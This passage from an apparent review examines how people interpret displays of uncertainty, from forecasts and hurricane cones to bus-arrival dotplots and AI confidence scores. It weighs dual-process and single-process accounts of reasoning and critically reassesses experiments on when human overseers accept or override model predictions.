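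Medical researchers have compared questions about the gist of a display, such as which treatment has the better survival rate, with questions about exact amounts. Bancilhon and colleagues describe a study by Feldman-Stewart and colleagues in which vertical bars with scales were best for gist questions, while rows of ovals were the best compromise across both kinds of question. Some researchers treat gist questions as a test of fast reasoning and exact questions as a test of slow reasoning. But Bancilhon and colleagues point out that this is an assumption and leave open whether a display can trigger a particular kind of reasoning.

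### Knowledge, effort and a single process

Differences between formats may depend more on what people know than on how much they can hold in mind. Many studies have found that graphs help people with poor numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers). In an experiment with weather maps, making the relevant features stand out drew people's eyes to them but improved their judgements only after they had learned what the features meant.

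If knowledge is the main cause, training should shrink the differences between formats, and people with the same working memory capacity should still differ if only some of them know the format. Dual-process theorists can accept both predictions, because practice can turn slow reasoning into fast reasoning. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate without testing people before and after training, with and without a second task. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since Padilla and colleagues cite a study in which experienced researchers misread error bars.

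People may also reasonably decide that thinking is not worth the effort. Suppose, as before, that checking a prediction carries a loss of 1 and accepting a wrong one a loss of 5, so the doctor should check any prediction below 80%. If the mental effort of checking adds a loss of 0.5, the threshold falls to 1 − 1.5/5, or 70%. Given her own losses, she would then be right to accept the 72% prediction about the mole, although an experimenter who ignored the effort would record a mistake.

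Researchers could pay more for correct decisions to test whether people are saving effort or don't know how to read an interval. If they are saving effort, higher pay should make them check more often and make fewer mistakes. If they don't know how to read an interval, it should help little. But this experiment could not rule out dual-process theory, because Evans and Stanovich also expect motivated people to reason slowly more often.

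Evidence-accumulation models are the most direct alternative to explanations based on fast and slow reasoning, because they don't assume two kinds of reasoning. In these models, a person gathers noisy evidence for and against each answer and responds when the total reaches a boundary. Under time pressure, people lower the boundary, so they answer sooner and make more mistakes.

Such a model can also produce the systematic errors that Evans and Stanovich regard as evidence for two processes. Suppose the boundaries for the right and wrong answers are at +1 and −1. The evidence drifts towards the right answer by an average of one unit per second, with a standard deviation of one unit over the same time. The person starts at −0.4 because a machine has suggested the wrong answer or a false conclusion sounds believable. She will answer correctly 71% of the time. If time pressure makes her halve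 both boundaries, her accuracy falls to 21%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The single process produces a systematic bias because she has less time to overcome her starting point.

This calculation means that errors that become more biased under time pressure are weak evidence for two kinds of reasoning. It does not address the other evidence Evans and Stanovich rely on, namely brain imaging and the link between intelligence and performance on problems that need slow reasoning.

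### Objections to dual-process theory

Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, questioned whether two-system theories are coherent and supported by the evidence. One of their objections was that features such as being fast, unconscious and automatic do not always occur together. Evans and Stanovich accept this but reply that a theory needs only one feature that reliably separates the two kinds of reasoning, which for them is dependence on working memory. They have also stopped using the terms System 1 and System 2, which wrongly imply two distinct systems in the brain.

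In 2018 the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh renewed the criticism of dividing reasoning into fast and slow types. The online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes their example of the bat-and-ball puzzle. People try to solve the puzzle intentionally, a supposed mark of slow reasoning, but they cannot stop the answer "10 cents" from coming to mind, a supposed mark of fast reasoning. Pennycook and colleagues (2018) replied that contemporary theorists had already rejected the version of the theory that Melnikoff and Bargh criticized.

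These replies defend the theory by narrowing its definition of fast reasoning. Under the narrower definition, neither a quick acceptance nor a mistake shows that an overseer reasoned fast. Researchers have to show that the overseer's answer did not depend on working memory. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argues that what remains of their theory looks much like the single-process account they oppose.

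De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, keeps the distinction between intuition and deliberation but rejects the idea that some answers are available only to slow reasoning. He cites experiments in which people answered a problem twice, first immediately, while under time pressure or doing a second task, and then with no time limit. Most people whose final answer was correct had also answered correctly the first time. In a large study by Lawson and colleagues, limiting deliberation lowered accuracy on reasoning problems from 62% to 52%, a smaller drop than the traditional theory suggests.

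De Neys also finds a logical problem. If slow reasoning intervenes when its answer conflicts with the fast one, it must already have produced an answer, so it must have been running before anything called for it. He proposes that fast reasoning can produce several competing answers of different strengths, and that people start to deliberate when the two leading answers are about equally strong. With strengths I₁ and I₂ between 0 and 1, he suggests measuring uncertainty as

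U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and assumes that people deliberate when U is above some threshold.

This can also be applied to machine advice, though De Neys does not do so. Suppose a doctor's hunch that a mole is malignant has a strength of 0.6, and "Benign, 95%" gives the opposite answer a strength of 0.9. Then U is 0.7. If "Benign, 72%" gives that answer a strength of only 0.7, U rises to 0.9. If she stops to think only when U exceeds 0.8, she would do so at 72% but not at 95%. If she had no hunch of her own, U for "Benign, 95%" would be 0.1 and she would accept it at once. Asking for her own answer first might therefore help, because she would then have an answer that could conflict with the machine's.

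These strengths are invented. Researchers would have to measure real ones separately, perhaps through confidence ratings, because if they inferred the strengths from whether people deliberated, no result could contradict the model. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior*, a commentary on De Neys, similarly questions whether his changes leave the theory simple and testable. Dunn (2023) sees little reason to keep the distinction and prefers to treat reasoning as a decision that combines several cues.

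### Two attempts to make the theory precise

*Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (Goldwyn, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) turned the two-bar example of Padilla and colleagues into computer simulations. The simulations use active inference, a mathematical framework in which a simulated viewer has probabilistic beliefs about what it cannot see directly and updates them after each observation. The program chooses where to look next by scoring possible sequences of glances. Each score is the expected penalty for unwanted outcomes minus the expected information gain, and the program favours sequences with low scores.

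Researchers built two simulated viewers. The fast one estimates the midpoint of the bars in a single step, with a bias towards the labelled marks on the axis. The slow one reads the bars one at a time, and its memory of the first height fades while it reads the second. Each simulation produces an answer, a sequence of glances and a record of how uncertainty changes, so the researchers could compare it with people's eye movements and response times. If people make the fast viewer's error, their answers should shift towards labelled values. Fading memory should instead make their answers less reliable when they take longer to move from one bar to the other.

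Goldwyn and colleagues have not yet fitted the simulations to human data. They also built the two viewers separately, so the work does not explain when a person would switch from fast to slow reasoning. The simulations would have to be extended to dotplots or intervals before they could predict how overseers use those displays.

Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, model choices instead of the steps that lead to them. They assume that slow reasoning controls a decision with probability α and always picks the best option. Otherwise, fast reasoning picks at random, with each option's chance proportional to its attractiveness, w. Economists call this a Luce rule. The probability of choosing option x from a set S is

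P(x) = (1 − α) × w(x) / (sum of w over S) + α × [1 if x is the best option, otherwise 0].

For example, suppose that accepting a prediction has an attractiveness of 6, checking it 3, and escalating it 1. Suppose also that checking is the best option and that α is 30%. The first row of the table shows how often the doctor would choose each option. In the second row, a larger "benign" label doubles the attractiveness of accepting. In the third row, a second task reduces α to 10%.

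| | Accept | Check | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original display | 42.0% | 51.0% | 7.0% |
| Larger "benign" label | 52.5% | 43.1% | 4.4% |
| Original display with a second task | 54.0% | 37.0% | 9.0% |

The label and the second task raise acceptance by almost the same amount, so an experimenter must also record escalations to tell their effects apart. With the second task, the doctor still accepts six times as often as she escalates, because the task does not change how attractive the options are. The ratio rises to twelve with the larger label. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that researchers can recover the order of preference, each option's attractiveness and α from choices among sets of two and three options. Experiments that offer only "accept" or "reject" therefore provide too little data to fit the model.

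The model fit data on choices between earlier and later rewards better than several standard models of choice did. But a good fit would not prove that people have two kinds of reasoning. Masatlioglu and Vu note that the same equation describes someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability α and otherwise chooses by the Luce rule. If a machine usually recommends the best option, a high α could come from an overseer who thinks carefully or from one who just follows the recommendation.

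## Experiments with weather, storm and bus forecasts

Forecasts are convenient for testing display formats. A computer predicts a temperature or an arrival time, different people see the prediction in different formats, and the outcome depends on chance. If participants know the penalty for each mistake, researchers can compare their decisions with a rational agent's.

In the road and bus experiments below, the researchers drew each outcome from the same distribution that they displayed, so a 20% chance of frost came true about one time in five. These forecasts could be imprecise or unlucky, but they couldn't be wrong in the way a model is when it calls a melanoma benign because its training data included few young patients. Participants had no other evidence about the outcome and no way to check the forecast. The experiments therefore measure how well people use accurate probabilities, but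 can't show whether people would notice inaccurate ones. A format that makes people act on good probabilities might make them act just as readily on bad ones.

### Salting the roads

Psychologists at the University of Washington have often used a game in which the player runs a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, used road-salting decisions to study what happens when forecasts become less accurate. In one such experiment, described by LeClerc (2014) in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, salting cost $1,000 a night in game money. Not salting cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing and nothing otherwise, so salting was the better choice whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%.

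The 304 students who took part saw an expected overnight low for each of 120 nights. One group saw only this forecast. Others also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or a program's recommendation, based on the 17% threshold, on whether to salt. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half the nights and 6.5°F on the other half.

The table covers students who began with the more accurate forecasts. It shows how much more they could expect to lose per night than a player who always made the best choice. The last row is for a player who ignores the forecasts and salts every night.

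| What students saw | Shortfall, accurate forecasts | Shortfall, less accurate forecasts | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |
| Nothing (salt every night) | $76 | $0 | n/a |

Students who saw a probability made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. Showing the probability as a percentage or as a frequency worked about equally well. But every group would have done better by salting every night. With the less accurate forecasts, the chance of freezing never fell below 26%, so salting was always the right choice.

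The payment rule may explain some of this risk-taking. Students earned one real dollar for every $1,000 above $24,000 in their final balance. Salting every night left them with exactly $24,000 and so earned them nothing, which meant they lost no real money if they gambled and failed.

Seeing the probability could make decisions worse near the threshold. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw a probability salted less often than those who didn't. Some of the students who saw one described their cut-off, which averaged 31% for the percentage group and 27 days in 100 for the frequency group. LeClerc coded the strategies of 155 students in these groups, and only two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

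The advice was always the best choice given the forecast, so students who followed it every night would have had no shortfall. Yet the students who received it did no better, statistically, than those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc notes that the program usually recommended salting and that the salt usually turned out to be unnecessary. At a 25% chance of freezing, correct advice to salt looks wrong three nights out of four. The students also didn't know how the program reached its recommendations. People could similarly rely too little on any machine that warns of unlikely but harmful events.

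After the forecasts became less accurate, students who saw probabilities salted more often on nights when salting was right under both levels of accuracy (72% of the time, up from 64%), while the others salted less often on those nights (58%, down from 63%). The probabilities had risen to reflect the greater uncertainty, but the temperatures looked the same as before.

Among students who began with the less accurate forecasts, however, the format made no detectable difference. When these students later received the accurate forecasts, they trusted them less than students who had seen them first (2.4 against 2.9) and made worse decisions with them. The experiment compared long runs of good and bad forecasts, so it does not show how people react to a single inaccurate forecast.

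*From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) compared graphs, text and synthetic speech in a shorter version of the game. A freeze cost three times as much as salting, so the 109 participants should have salted when the chance of freezing was above 33%. Those who saw graphs or text started salting within about 0.15°F of the best temperature. Listeners waited until the forecast was 0.4 to 0.5 degrees colder, which was riskier. Yet listeners gave the forecasts the highest ratings for usefulness, clarity and accuracy, which the researchers used as a measure of trust. People who read text decided about as well as those who saw graphs but were less confident.

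Listeners could replay the forecast but heard it only once on 72% of trials. Some may have forgotten the numbers, though the researchers did not test their memory. Adding "might" and "could" to the text, or pauses to the speech, did not detectably change when people started salting. Stronger versions had no detectable effect either in a second experiment with 396 people. The forecasts contained numbers with or without the hedges, so people may have relied on the numbers.

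### Reading a range as a definite value

Some readers of temperature forecasts mistake an uncertainty interval for the day's range of temperatures, which psychologists call a deterministic construal error. If a forecast gives tomorrow's high as 60°F, with a range from 54 to 66, these readers may take 54 to be the overnight low, and so have no reason to look for the uncertainty they missed.

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) suggests that people are less likely to make this error with text than with graphs. "The high could be anywhere from 54 to 66" is hard to mistake for a forecast of the overnight low. Stokes and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn in which text worked better than graphics for showing such ranges.

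People can also judge the same uncertainty differently depending on the quantity it applies to. CU Boulder's *How numbers can trick your brain* describes research by Nicholas Reinholtz and colleagues, published in *Cognition* in December 2025. In one experiment, about 200 American adults estimated a range for either a company's revenue or its profit after a fixed cost. The uncertainty was the same in both cases. For example, if revenue will be between $90 million and $110 million and costs are fixed at $80 million, profit will be between $10 million and $30 million, so both ranges are $20 million wide. But participants gave much wider ranges for revenue, apparently because they expect bigger numbers to vary more.

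A change of units may have a similar effect. A shop that expects to sell 30 to 40 twelve-packs of soda also expects to sell 360 to 480 cans, but a range of 120 cans can feel less certain than a range of 10 packs. Participants in the revenue experiment produced ranges instead of acting on displayed ones, so it is unknown how much this matters for overseers. If it does matter, a designer could make a model look more or less certain by choosing what it predicts.

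### Hurricane cones and possible tracks

The US National Hurricane Center publishes maps with a cone that shows where the centre of a storm may go from its current position. Forecasters base the cone's width on five years of past forecasts, so that the centre has about a 66% chance of staying inside it. The cone gets wider because forecasts become less accurate further ahead. It does not show the size of the storm.

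Many readers nevertheless think the widening cone shows a growing storm. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, attribute this to the cone's outline and increasing width, which are the most noticeable things on the map. An outlined area on a map usually shows how far something extends. Someone who reads the cone this way may expect a huge storm where it is wide and feel safe just outside the border.

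Ruginski, Padilla and colleagues had earlier compared five displays by asking people how much damage a storm would do at a given location. Three were summary displays based on the cone, one showed only the average track, and one showed a set of possible tracks. If a storm's strength does not change, expected damage along the centre line should fall further ahead, because the storm is less certain to go there. People who mistake the cone's width for the storm's size would expect damage to rise instead. People who saw cones were more likely than those who saw the set of tracks to say that the storm was growing.

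A set of possible storm tracks has no outline to mistake for the edge of a storm, but Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr found that people can give too much weight to individual tracks when they judge a single location. Suppose a map shows 20 tracks, and one passes through a town while another town ten miles away lies in a gap between two tracks. The two towns face nearly the same risk, because the tracks are only a sample of the paths the storm could take, and a new sample would put the lines in different places. In later experiments, Padilla, Creem-Regehr and William Thompson found that people expected more damage at a location when a track crossed it. Showing more tracks, or explaining what they meant, reduced the effect but did not remove it.

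Tracks therefore seem better for judging the overall spread and worse for judging a particular place. A resident deciding whether to evacuate cares about one address, so giving the probability for that address might work better than either map. The studies did not test this. They measured beliefs about storm size and damage, and participants faced no penalty for wrong decisions.

In 2024 the National Hurricane Center began testing a redesigned map that also colours inland areas under a storm watch or warning. This should help people in danger outside the cone, but the cone's outline still widens.

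### Catching a bus

Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, surveyed users of OneBusAway, a phone app that predicts bus arrivals. A common complaint was that passengers stayed at home because the app showed the bus running late, then missed it when it made up the time, a risk that a single predicted time doesn't show.

The researchers then asked 541 people, most of them users of the app, to use graphs to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a bus would arrive within ten minutes. The graphs were a smooth density curve, a set of stripes, and quantile dotplots with 20 or 100 dots. When the correct probability was 50%, estimates from the 20-dot plot had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Estimates from the density curve varied about 1.15 times as much. The 100-dot plot was no better than the curve, perhaps because people did not want to count that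 many dots.

This was a small gain, and participants only estimated probabilities. Fernandes and colleagues tested whether such displays also improve decisions. They recruited 408 people online, who each made up to 40 decisions about when to arrive at a bus stop. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins for each minute watching television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. If they missed the bus, they had to wait for the next one, which came about half an hour later. After each decision they saw when the bus came, and they received a small cash bonus based on their coins.

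One of the ten displays gave only the most likely arrival time. Three added a sentence stating the time after which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving. The others were an interval, a density curve, a density curve with an interval, dotplots with 20 and 50 dots, and a cumulative curve, which showed the chance at each minute that the bus had not yet come. With the 50-dot plot, a passenger willing to miss the bus 3 times in 50 could count three dots from the left and get to the stop at the time shown by the third dot.

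By the last decision, people with the 50-dot plot could expect to earn 97% of the best possible score, five percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty. Their results were also more consistent. The cumulative curve worked nearly as well. Among the text displays, the 60% and 99% sentences worked almost as well as the 20-dot plot, but the 85% sentence was little better than showing no uncertainty.

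Fernandes and colleagues think this is because a sentence gives only one point on the distribution. Someone catching a bus to an important meeting might want to be 99% sure of catching it, while someone meeting friends might accept 85%. A dotplot or cumulative curve works for both people, but a sentence suits only some goals. This explains why one sentence might work better than another, but not why the 85% sentence did badly.

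Ignoring the forecasts and always arriving at the same well-chosen time, as described earlier, would have earned about 93% on average. The 50-dot group earned 97%, a gain of a little over half of what the forecasts could add to that strategy. The group that saw no uncertainty earned 92%, so it gained nothing from the forecasts.

The advantage of dots over text is less certain. Wu and colleagues reanalysed the data, averaging over all decisions instead of using only the last one, and scored each scenario separately. Text ranked first in all three scenarios, with the 60% sentence best in two and the 85% sentence best in the other. The 50-dot plot ranked fourth in two scenarios and eighth in the other. They used a different statistical model and could not reproduce the original scores exactly, so their ranking is not definitive either. But because the advantage of dots depends on the method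 of analysis, it is weak support for a general rule that designers should use dotplots.

The reanalysis also found that most of the loss came from choosing a poor arrival time, even though people had noticed much of the information in the displays. People shown intervals had the most trouble using what they saw to choose well. Participants also had little reason to try hard, because using the forecasts perfectly would have earned them less than 30 cents more over the whole experiment than ignoring them.

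### Animated outcomes

A hypothetical outcome plot animates a distribution by showing one possible outcome after another. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, compared it with two static displays, error bars and violin plots. They told 288 people that scientists had measured chemicals in many vials of seawater, and showed each person the measurements in one of the three formats. The animation changed every 0.4 seconds, and viewers could pause it or step through it.

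The animation helped most when people had to estimate how often a vial contained more of chemical B than of chemical A. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| 85% (A and B rise and fall together) | 10 | 63 | 60 |

With the animation, people could count the frames in which B was higher. With error bars, they had to work out how often one distribution would exceed the other, and many gave answers below 50% even though B's average was higher. The comparison in the last row is unfair because the amounts of A and B were strongly correlated and only the animation showed this. In the other rows, all three displays gave the information needed to answer.

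For questions about a single chemical, the animation was usually no better. When measurements varied widely, people estimated the average less accurately from the animation because they had to combine many jumping lines in their heads. The typical viewer watched 89 frames per screen, which took roughly 36 seconds, and a doctor or driver may not have that long.

Participants also estimated probabilities rather than making decisions. In the fantasy sports experiment described earlier, people also had to compare two distributions, and the animation conveyed less information than the static displays. Animation's advantage may therefore depend on which static display researchers compare it with and how long people watch.

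### When natural frequencies help

Dotplots and animations replace a probability with cases that people can count. Text can do something similar with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as a person might meet them in experience. In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people solve some probability problems better when the problems are written this way.

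Suppose a town's roads freeze on 10% of winter nights. An alarm sounds on 80% of the nights when they freeze and on 20% of the nights when they don't. If the alarm sounds tonight, how likely is ice? Bayes' rule gives

P(ice given alarm) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

With natural frequencies, the same problem starts with 1,000 nights. The roads freeze on 100 of them, and the alarm sounds on 80 of those. It also sounds on 180 of the 900 nights without freezing. The roads therefore freeze on 80 of the 260 nights when the alarm sounds, which is again about 31%. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader doesn't have to multiply by it. Just rewriting 80% as "80 of 100" and 20% as "20 of 100" would leave that step to the reader.

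Natural frequencies help people solve Bayesian reasoning problems, but most people still get them wrong. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of 35 studies and found that about 4% of people solved the problems when the numbers were given as probabilities, and about 24% when they were given as natural frequencies.

This also helps to explain why the frequency did no better than the percentage in the road-salting game. Both formats gave the final chance of freezing, so students did not have to combine a base rate with an error rate. Natural frequencies should help an overseer who knows only how often an alarm catches ice and how often it sounds when there is none, but they should add little for one who already sees a calibrated "31% chance of ice".

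## Experiments in which people accept or override a model

The road and bus games gave players accurate probabilities and no other evidence. Someone overseeing a model usually has evidence of her own, and the model's confidence may be wrong. Experiments on model advice are closer to this situation because participants see the facts of a case along with a prediction, and decide whether to use it.

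In some of these experiments, people choose between two answers and have no way to get a prediction checked, which limits how much a display of uncertainty can help. A model that picks the more likely of two answers always has a confidence above 50%. If that confidence is calibrated and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, someone with no useful evidence of their own should accept every prediction, whether the confidence is 55% or 95%, and no display can improve on that policy. A display can still help people who have evidence the model lacks, because they can override the model where their evidence is strong and its confidence is low. It can also help people who override too often, if it steers their overrides towards the predictions most likely to be wrong.

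### Showing uncertainty or leaving it out

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing people an AI's uncertainty improves their decisions. The 445 online participants each made 40 decisions about people described in census, credit or student records, such as whether a student would pass a class. One group worked without AI, one saw an AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a graphic of its probability. After each decision, all participants learned whether they had been right. The AI was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the task.

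The published test statistics imply that the prediction raised accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations, a measure of how much people doing the same task differed from each other. Showing the uncertainty as well raised it by a further 0.27 (p = 0.049), enough to move an average participant from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. The 95% interval for that gain runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.5, so the true benefit could be trivial or nearly half as large as that of the prediction itself. People who saw the uncertainty also had a better sense of when they were right and did not take detectably longer to decide.

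Marusich and colleagues did not ask participants for a first answer, and they reported accuracy but not how often people accepted the predictions. The gain may therefore have come from better-chosen overrides or just from fewer of them. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw uncertainty did better than the AI predictions they received, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw predictions alone. Everyone else would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction, which is unsurprising because the participants and the AI had the same information.

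The paper attributes the benefit to well-calibrated uncertainty, but the check it describes can't establish calibration. The researchers calculated a Brier score for each case, which is the squared difference between the model's probability for an outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't). Scores were low when the AI was right and high when it was wrong. This is almost guaranteed for a two-way choice, because a model that is right gave the true answer a probability above 50% and so scores below 0.25, while a model that is wrong scores above 0.25. Suppose a model had 99% confidence in every prediction but was right only 80% of the time. It would be badly overconfident, yet it would still score 0.0001 when right and 0.98 when wrong. The experiment therefore shows that one uncertainty estimate helped a little, but not how well calibrated that estimate was.

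Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*, found no detectable improvement in a different task. Online workers played admissions officers and estimated the percentile rank of each applicant to a graduate programme, using test scores, grades and two other facts. A linear regression model supplied predictions. Participants could adopt the prediction or enter their own figure, and earned a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 50 people and then with 27 others who judged different applicants.

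The model's predictions reduced people's average error by 9 to 10 percentile points for applicants the model was confident about, and by about 5 points for the others. Adding a display of uncertainty had a much smaller effect. It lowered the average error on confident predictions by about 1.5 points in both groups. On uncertain predictions, it lowered the error by 1.5 points in the first group and raised it by 2.1 in the second. None of these differences was statistically significant.

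### Question marks and violin plots

Zhao and colleagues compared two displays of that uncertainty, a violin plot and a row of question marks. The question marks worked like the stars in a product rating, with more gold marks for more uncertainty. Each person judged the same six applicants in every format, three with confident predictions and three with uncertain ones. The table shows how often people adopted the model's prediction.

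| | Prediction alone | Violin plot | Question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, confident predictions | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| First group, uncertain predictions | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| **Difference** | **1 point** | **12 points** | **22 points** |
| Second group, confident predictions | 56% | 69% | 70% |
| Second group, uncertain predictions | 38% | 44% | 30% |
| **Difference** | **18 points** | **25 points** | **40 points** |

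In both groups, adoption followed the model's confidence most closely with question marks and least closely with no display. The evidence that question marks work better than violin plots is weaker than this pattern suggests. People adopted significantly more confident predictions with question marks than with violin plots only in the first group, and significantly fewer uncertain predictions only in the second. Zhao and colleagues had planned to report only results that held in both groups, and neither of these did. The two displays, taken together, did raise adoption of confident predictions in both groups.

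The paper's text and chart give different sizes for that effect. According to the text, 60–65% of people adopted confident predictions with an uncertainty display and only 35–40% did without one. The chart, like the table above, puts the second figure at 56–59%. The error in the text seems to come from misreading a change in odds, meaning the chance of adopting divided by the chance of not adopting. The displays multiplied the odds by 1.56 in the first group and 1.85 in the second. Treating those multipliers as the odds themselves gives 1.56/2.56 = 61% and 1.85/2.85 = 65%, which leaves 39% and 35% for the comparison. Going by the chart, the displays raised adoption by 10 to 14 percentage points, rather than the 25 implied by the text.

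People trusted the model more with the violin plot than with question marks, rating it as more reliable and reporting more confidence in it. A designer who chose between the two formats by asking users would probably pick the violin plot, even though people's decisions followed the model's uncertainty more closely with question marks.

Most of the reasons people gave for their decisions were unrelated to the display. Half of the reasons for adopting a prediction were that it seemed reasonable or matched the person's own view, and 12% were that its uncertainty was low. Of the reasons for rejecting one, 63% were that it seemed wrong or unrealistic, and 13% were that its uncertainty was high. People mentioned uncertainty more often when the display used question marks than when it used violin plots.

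The violin plot may have done worse because its width means little without something to compare it with, whereas a row of question marks has its own scale. Participants could tell wide from narrow in the quiz they had to pass before the task, because it showed a high-uncertainty and a low-uncertainty display side by side, but during the task they saw one plot at a time.

Two features of the design make the results hard to apply elsewhere. The same six applicants appeared in every format, so someone who had seen an applicant with four gold marks might remember the marks when the prediction later appeared alone. This would make the formats look more alike than they are. The researchers also chose the uncertain cases partly because the applicants' actual results were unusual, so high uncertainty went with poor predictions. A developer can't select cases this way because the outcomes are still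 unknown.

### Needles and dotplots

In a second experiment, Marusich and colleagues varied the display for 600 new participants doing the same three tasks. Each participant saw either a needle gauge or a dotplot, which showed either a single probability or a distribution. The researchers had predicted that distributions would work better than single probabilities, and that dotplots would show distributions better than needles would.

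Neither prediction held. Accuracy did not differ detectably between single probabilities and distributions (p = 0.60) or between needles and dotplots (p = 0.69), and neither did response times (p = 0.81 and p = 0.91, respectively).

Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the formats work equally well. The 95% interval for each comparison, calculated from the published statistics, reaches about 0.2 standard deviations. Showing uncertainty at all added 0.27 standard deviations in the first experiment, so the data are compatible with a format effect about three quarters as large as the effect of having a display.

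To claim equivalence, researchers would have to choose beforehand the smallest difference that matters, then show that the interval excludes it. This experiment would support equivalence if that difference were 0.25, but not if it were 0.1. Halving the width of the interval would take about 2,400 participants.

The abstract also describes the benefits of showing uncertainty as general across formats, which the design doesn't support. Everyone in the second experiment saw some form of uncertainty, so the experiment could compare the four displays with each other but couldn't show that any of them was better than showing predictions alone.

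Dotplots were also unlikely to do better on this task. In the bus experiment, people had to find the point with only a few dots to its left, which is hard to do with a plain interval. Here they had to see which of two answers was more likely. A needle shows that as clearly as twenty dots do, and the spread around the probability should not change a rational person's choice. The result is good evidence that elaborate graphs add little to a simple two-way choice, but it is weak evidence about decisions that depend on the tail of a distribution.

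### Percentages and frequencies

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared showing a model's confidence as a percentage with showing it as a frequency, in a task much like the mole example. Fifty people with no training in skin cancer, many of them students, judged photographs of 15 moles, three of which were melanomas. They gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. One group saw no confidence figure, and the other three saw either the model's raw confidence as a percentage, a calibrated percentage, or a calibrated frequency. The AI was right about 12 of the 15 images (80%). Participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with its help, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

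Participants disagreed with the model in 375 of the 750 decisions, and switched to its answer in 200 of those cases. In the frequency group, people switched more often when the model's confidence was higher (p < 0.001). In the other groups, switching had no detectable relation to confidence.

Yet people in the frequency group were no better at resisting wrong advice. When a participant had the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, people switched 44% of the time with no confidence figure, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with the frequency (p = 0.722). Across all four groups, they switched to wrong advice in 46 of 86 cases and to right advice in 154 of 289. Both rates are 53%, so participants as a whole showed no ability to tell good advice from bad.

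Following the AI's confidence did not protect people from its errors, because some of its wrong classifications had high confidence scores. It classified one melanoma as benign with a raw confidence of 94%. The share of participants who correctly identified the cancer fell from 86% before they saw this advice to 46% afterwards. Anyone who switched more readily at high confidence would have been especially likely to accept the wrong diagnosis.

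The AI was wrong about only three images, so the results on wrong advice depend heavily on which three they were. These results are also too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm from the frequency format. The 95% interval for the difference between the frequency group and the group that saw no confidence figure runs from 19 percentage points fewer wrong switches to 44 points more.

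The frequency sentence also gave different information from the percentage. For an image with a calibrated confidence of 72%, the percentage group saw "72". The frequency group read that the AI would predict 72 of 100 similar samples to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The researchers got the second number by multiplying 100 by 72% twice.

That calculation describes a model that answers at random, predicting "benign" for 72 of 100 similar moles and "cancer" for the other 28. An ordinary classifier always gives the more likely answer, so it would predict "benign" for all 100 moles and be correct on 72 of them. The table shows how the counts compare at other levels of confidence.

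| Calibrated confidence | Counts by the researchers' method | Counts that match the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 predicted benign, 36 of them benign | 100 predicted benign, 60 of them benign |
| 72% | 72 predicted benign, 51 of them benign | 100 predicted benign, 72 of them benign |
| 85% | 85 predicted benign, 72 of them benign | 100 predicted benign, 85 of them benign |
| 95% | 95 predicted benign, 90 of them benign | 100 predicted benign, 95 of them benign |

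A careful reader could divide 51 by 72 and get a figure close to the original percentage, but one who remembered only "51" and "100" would think the prediction barely better than a coin toss. As confidence rises 35 points, from 60% to 95%, the last number in the sentence rises by 54, from 36 to 90. People in the frequency group may have responded more to confidence because the differences looked bigger, rather than because counts are easier to understand. They did not rate the frequency as easier to understand than the percentages.

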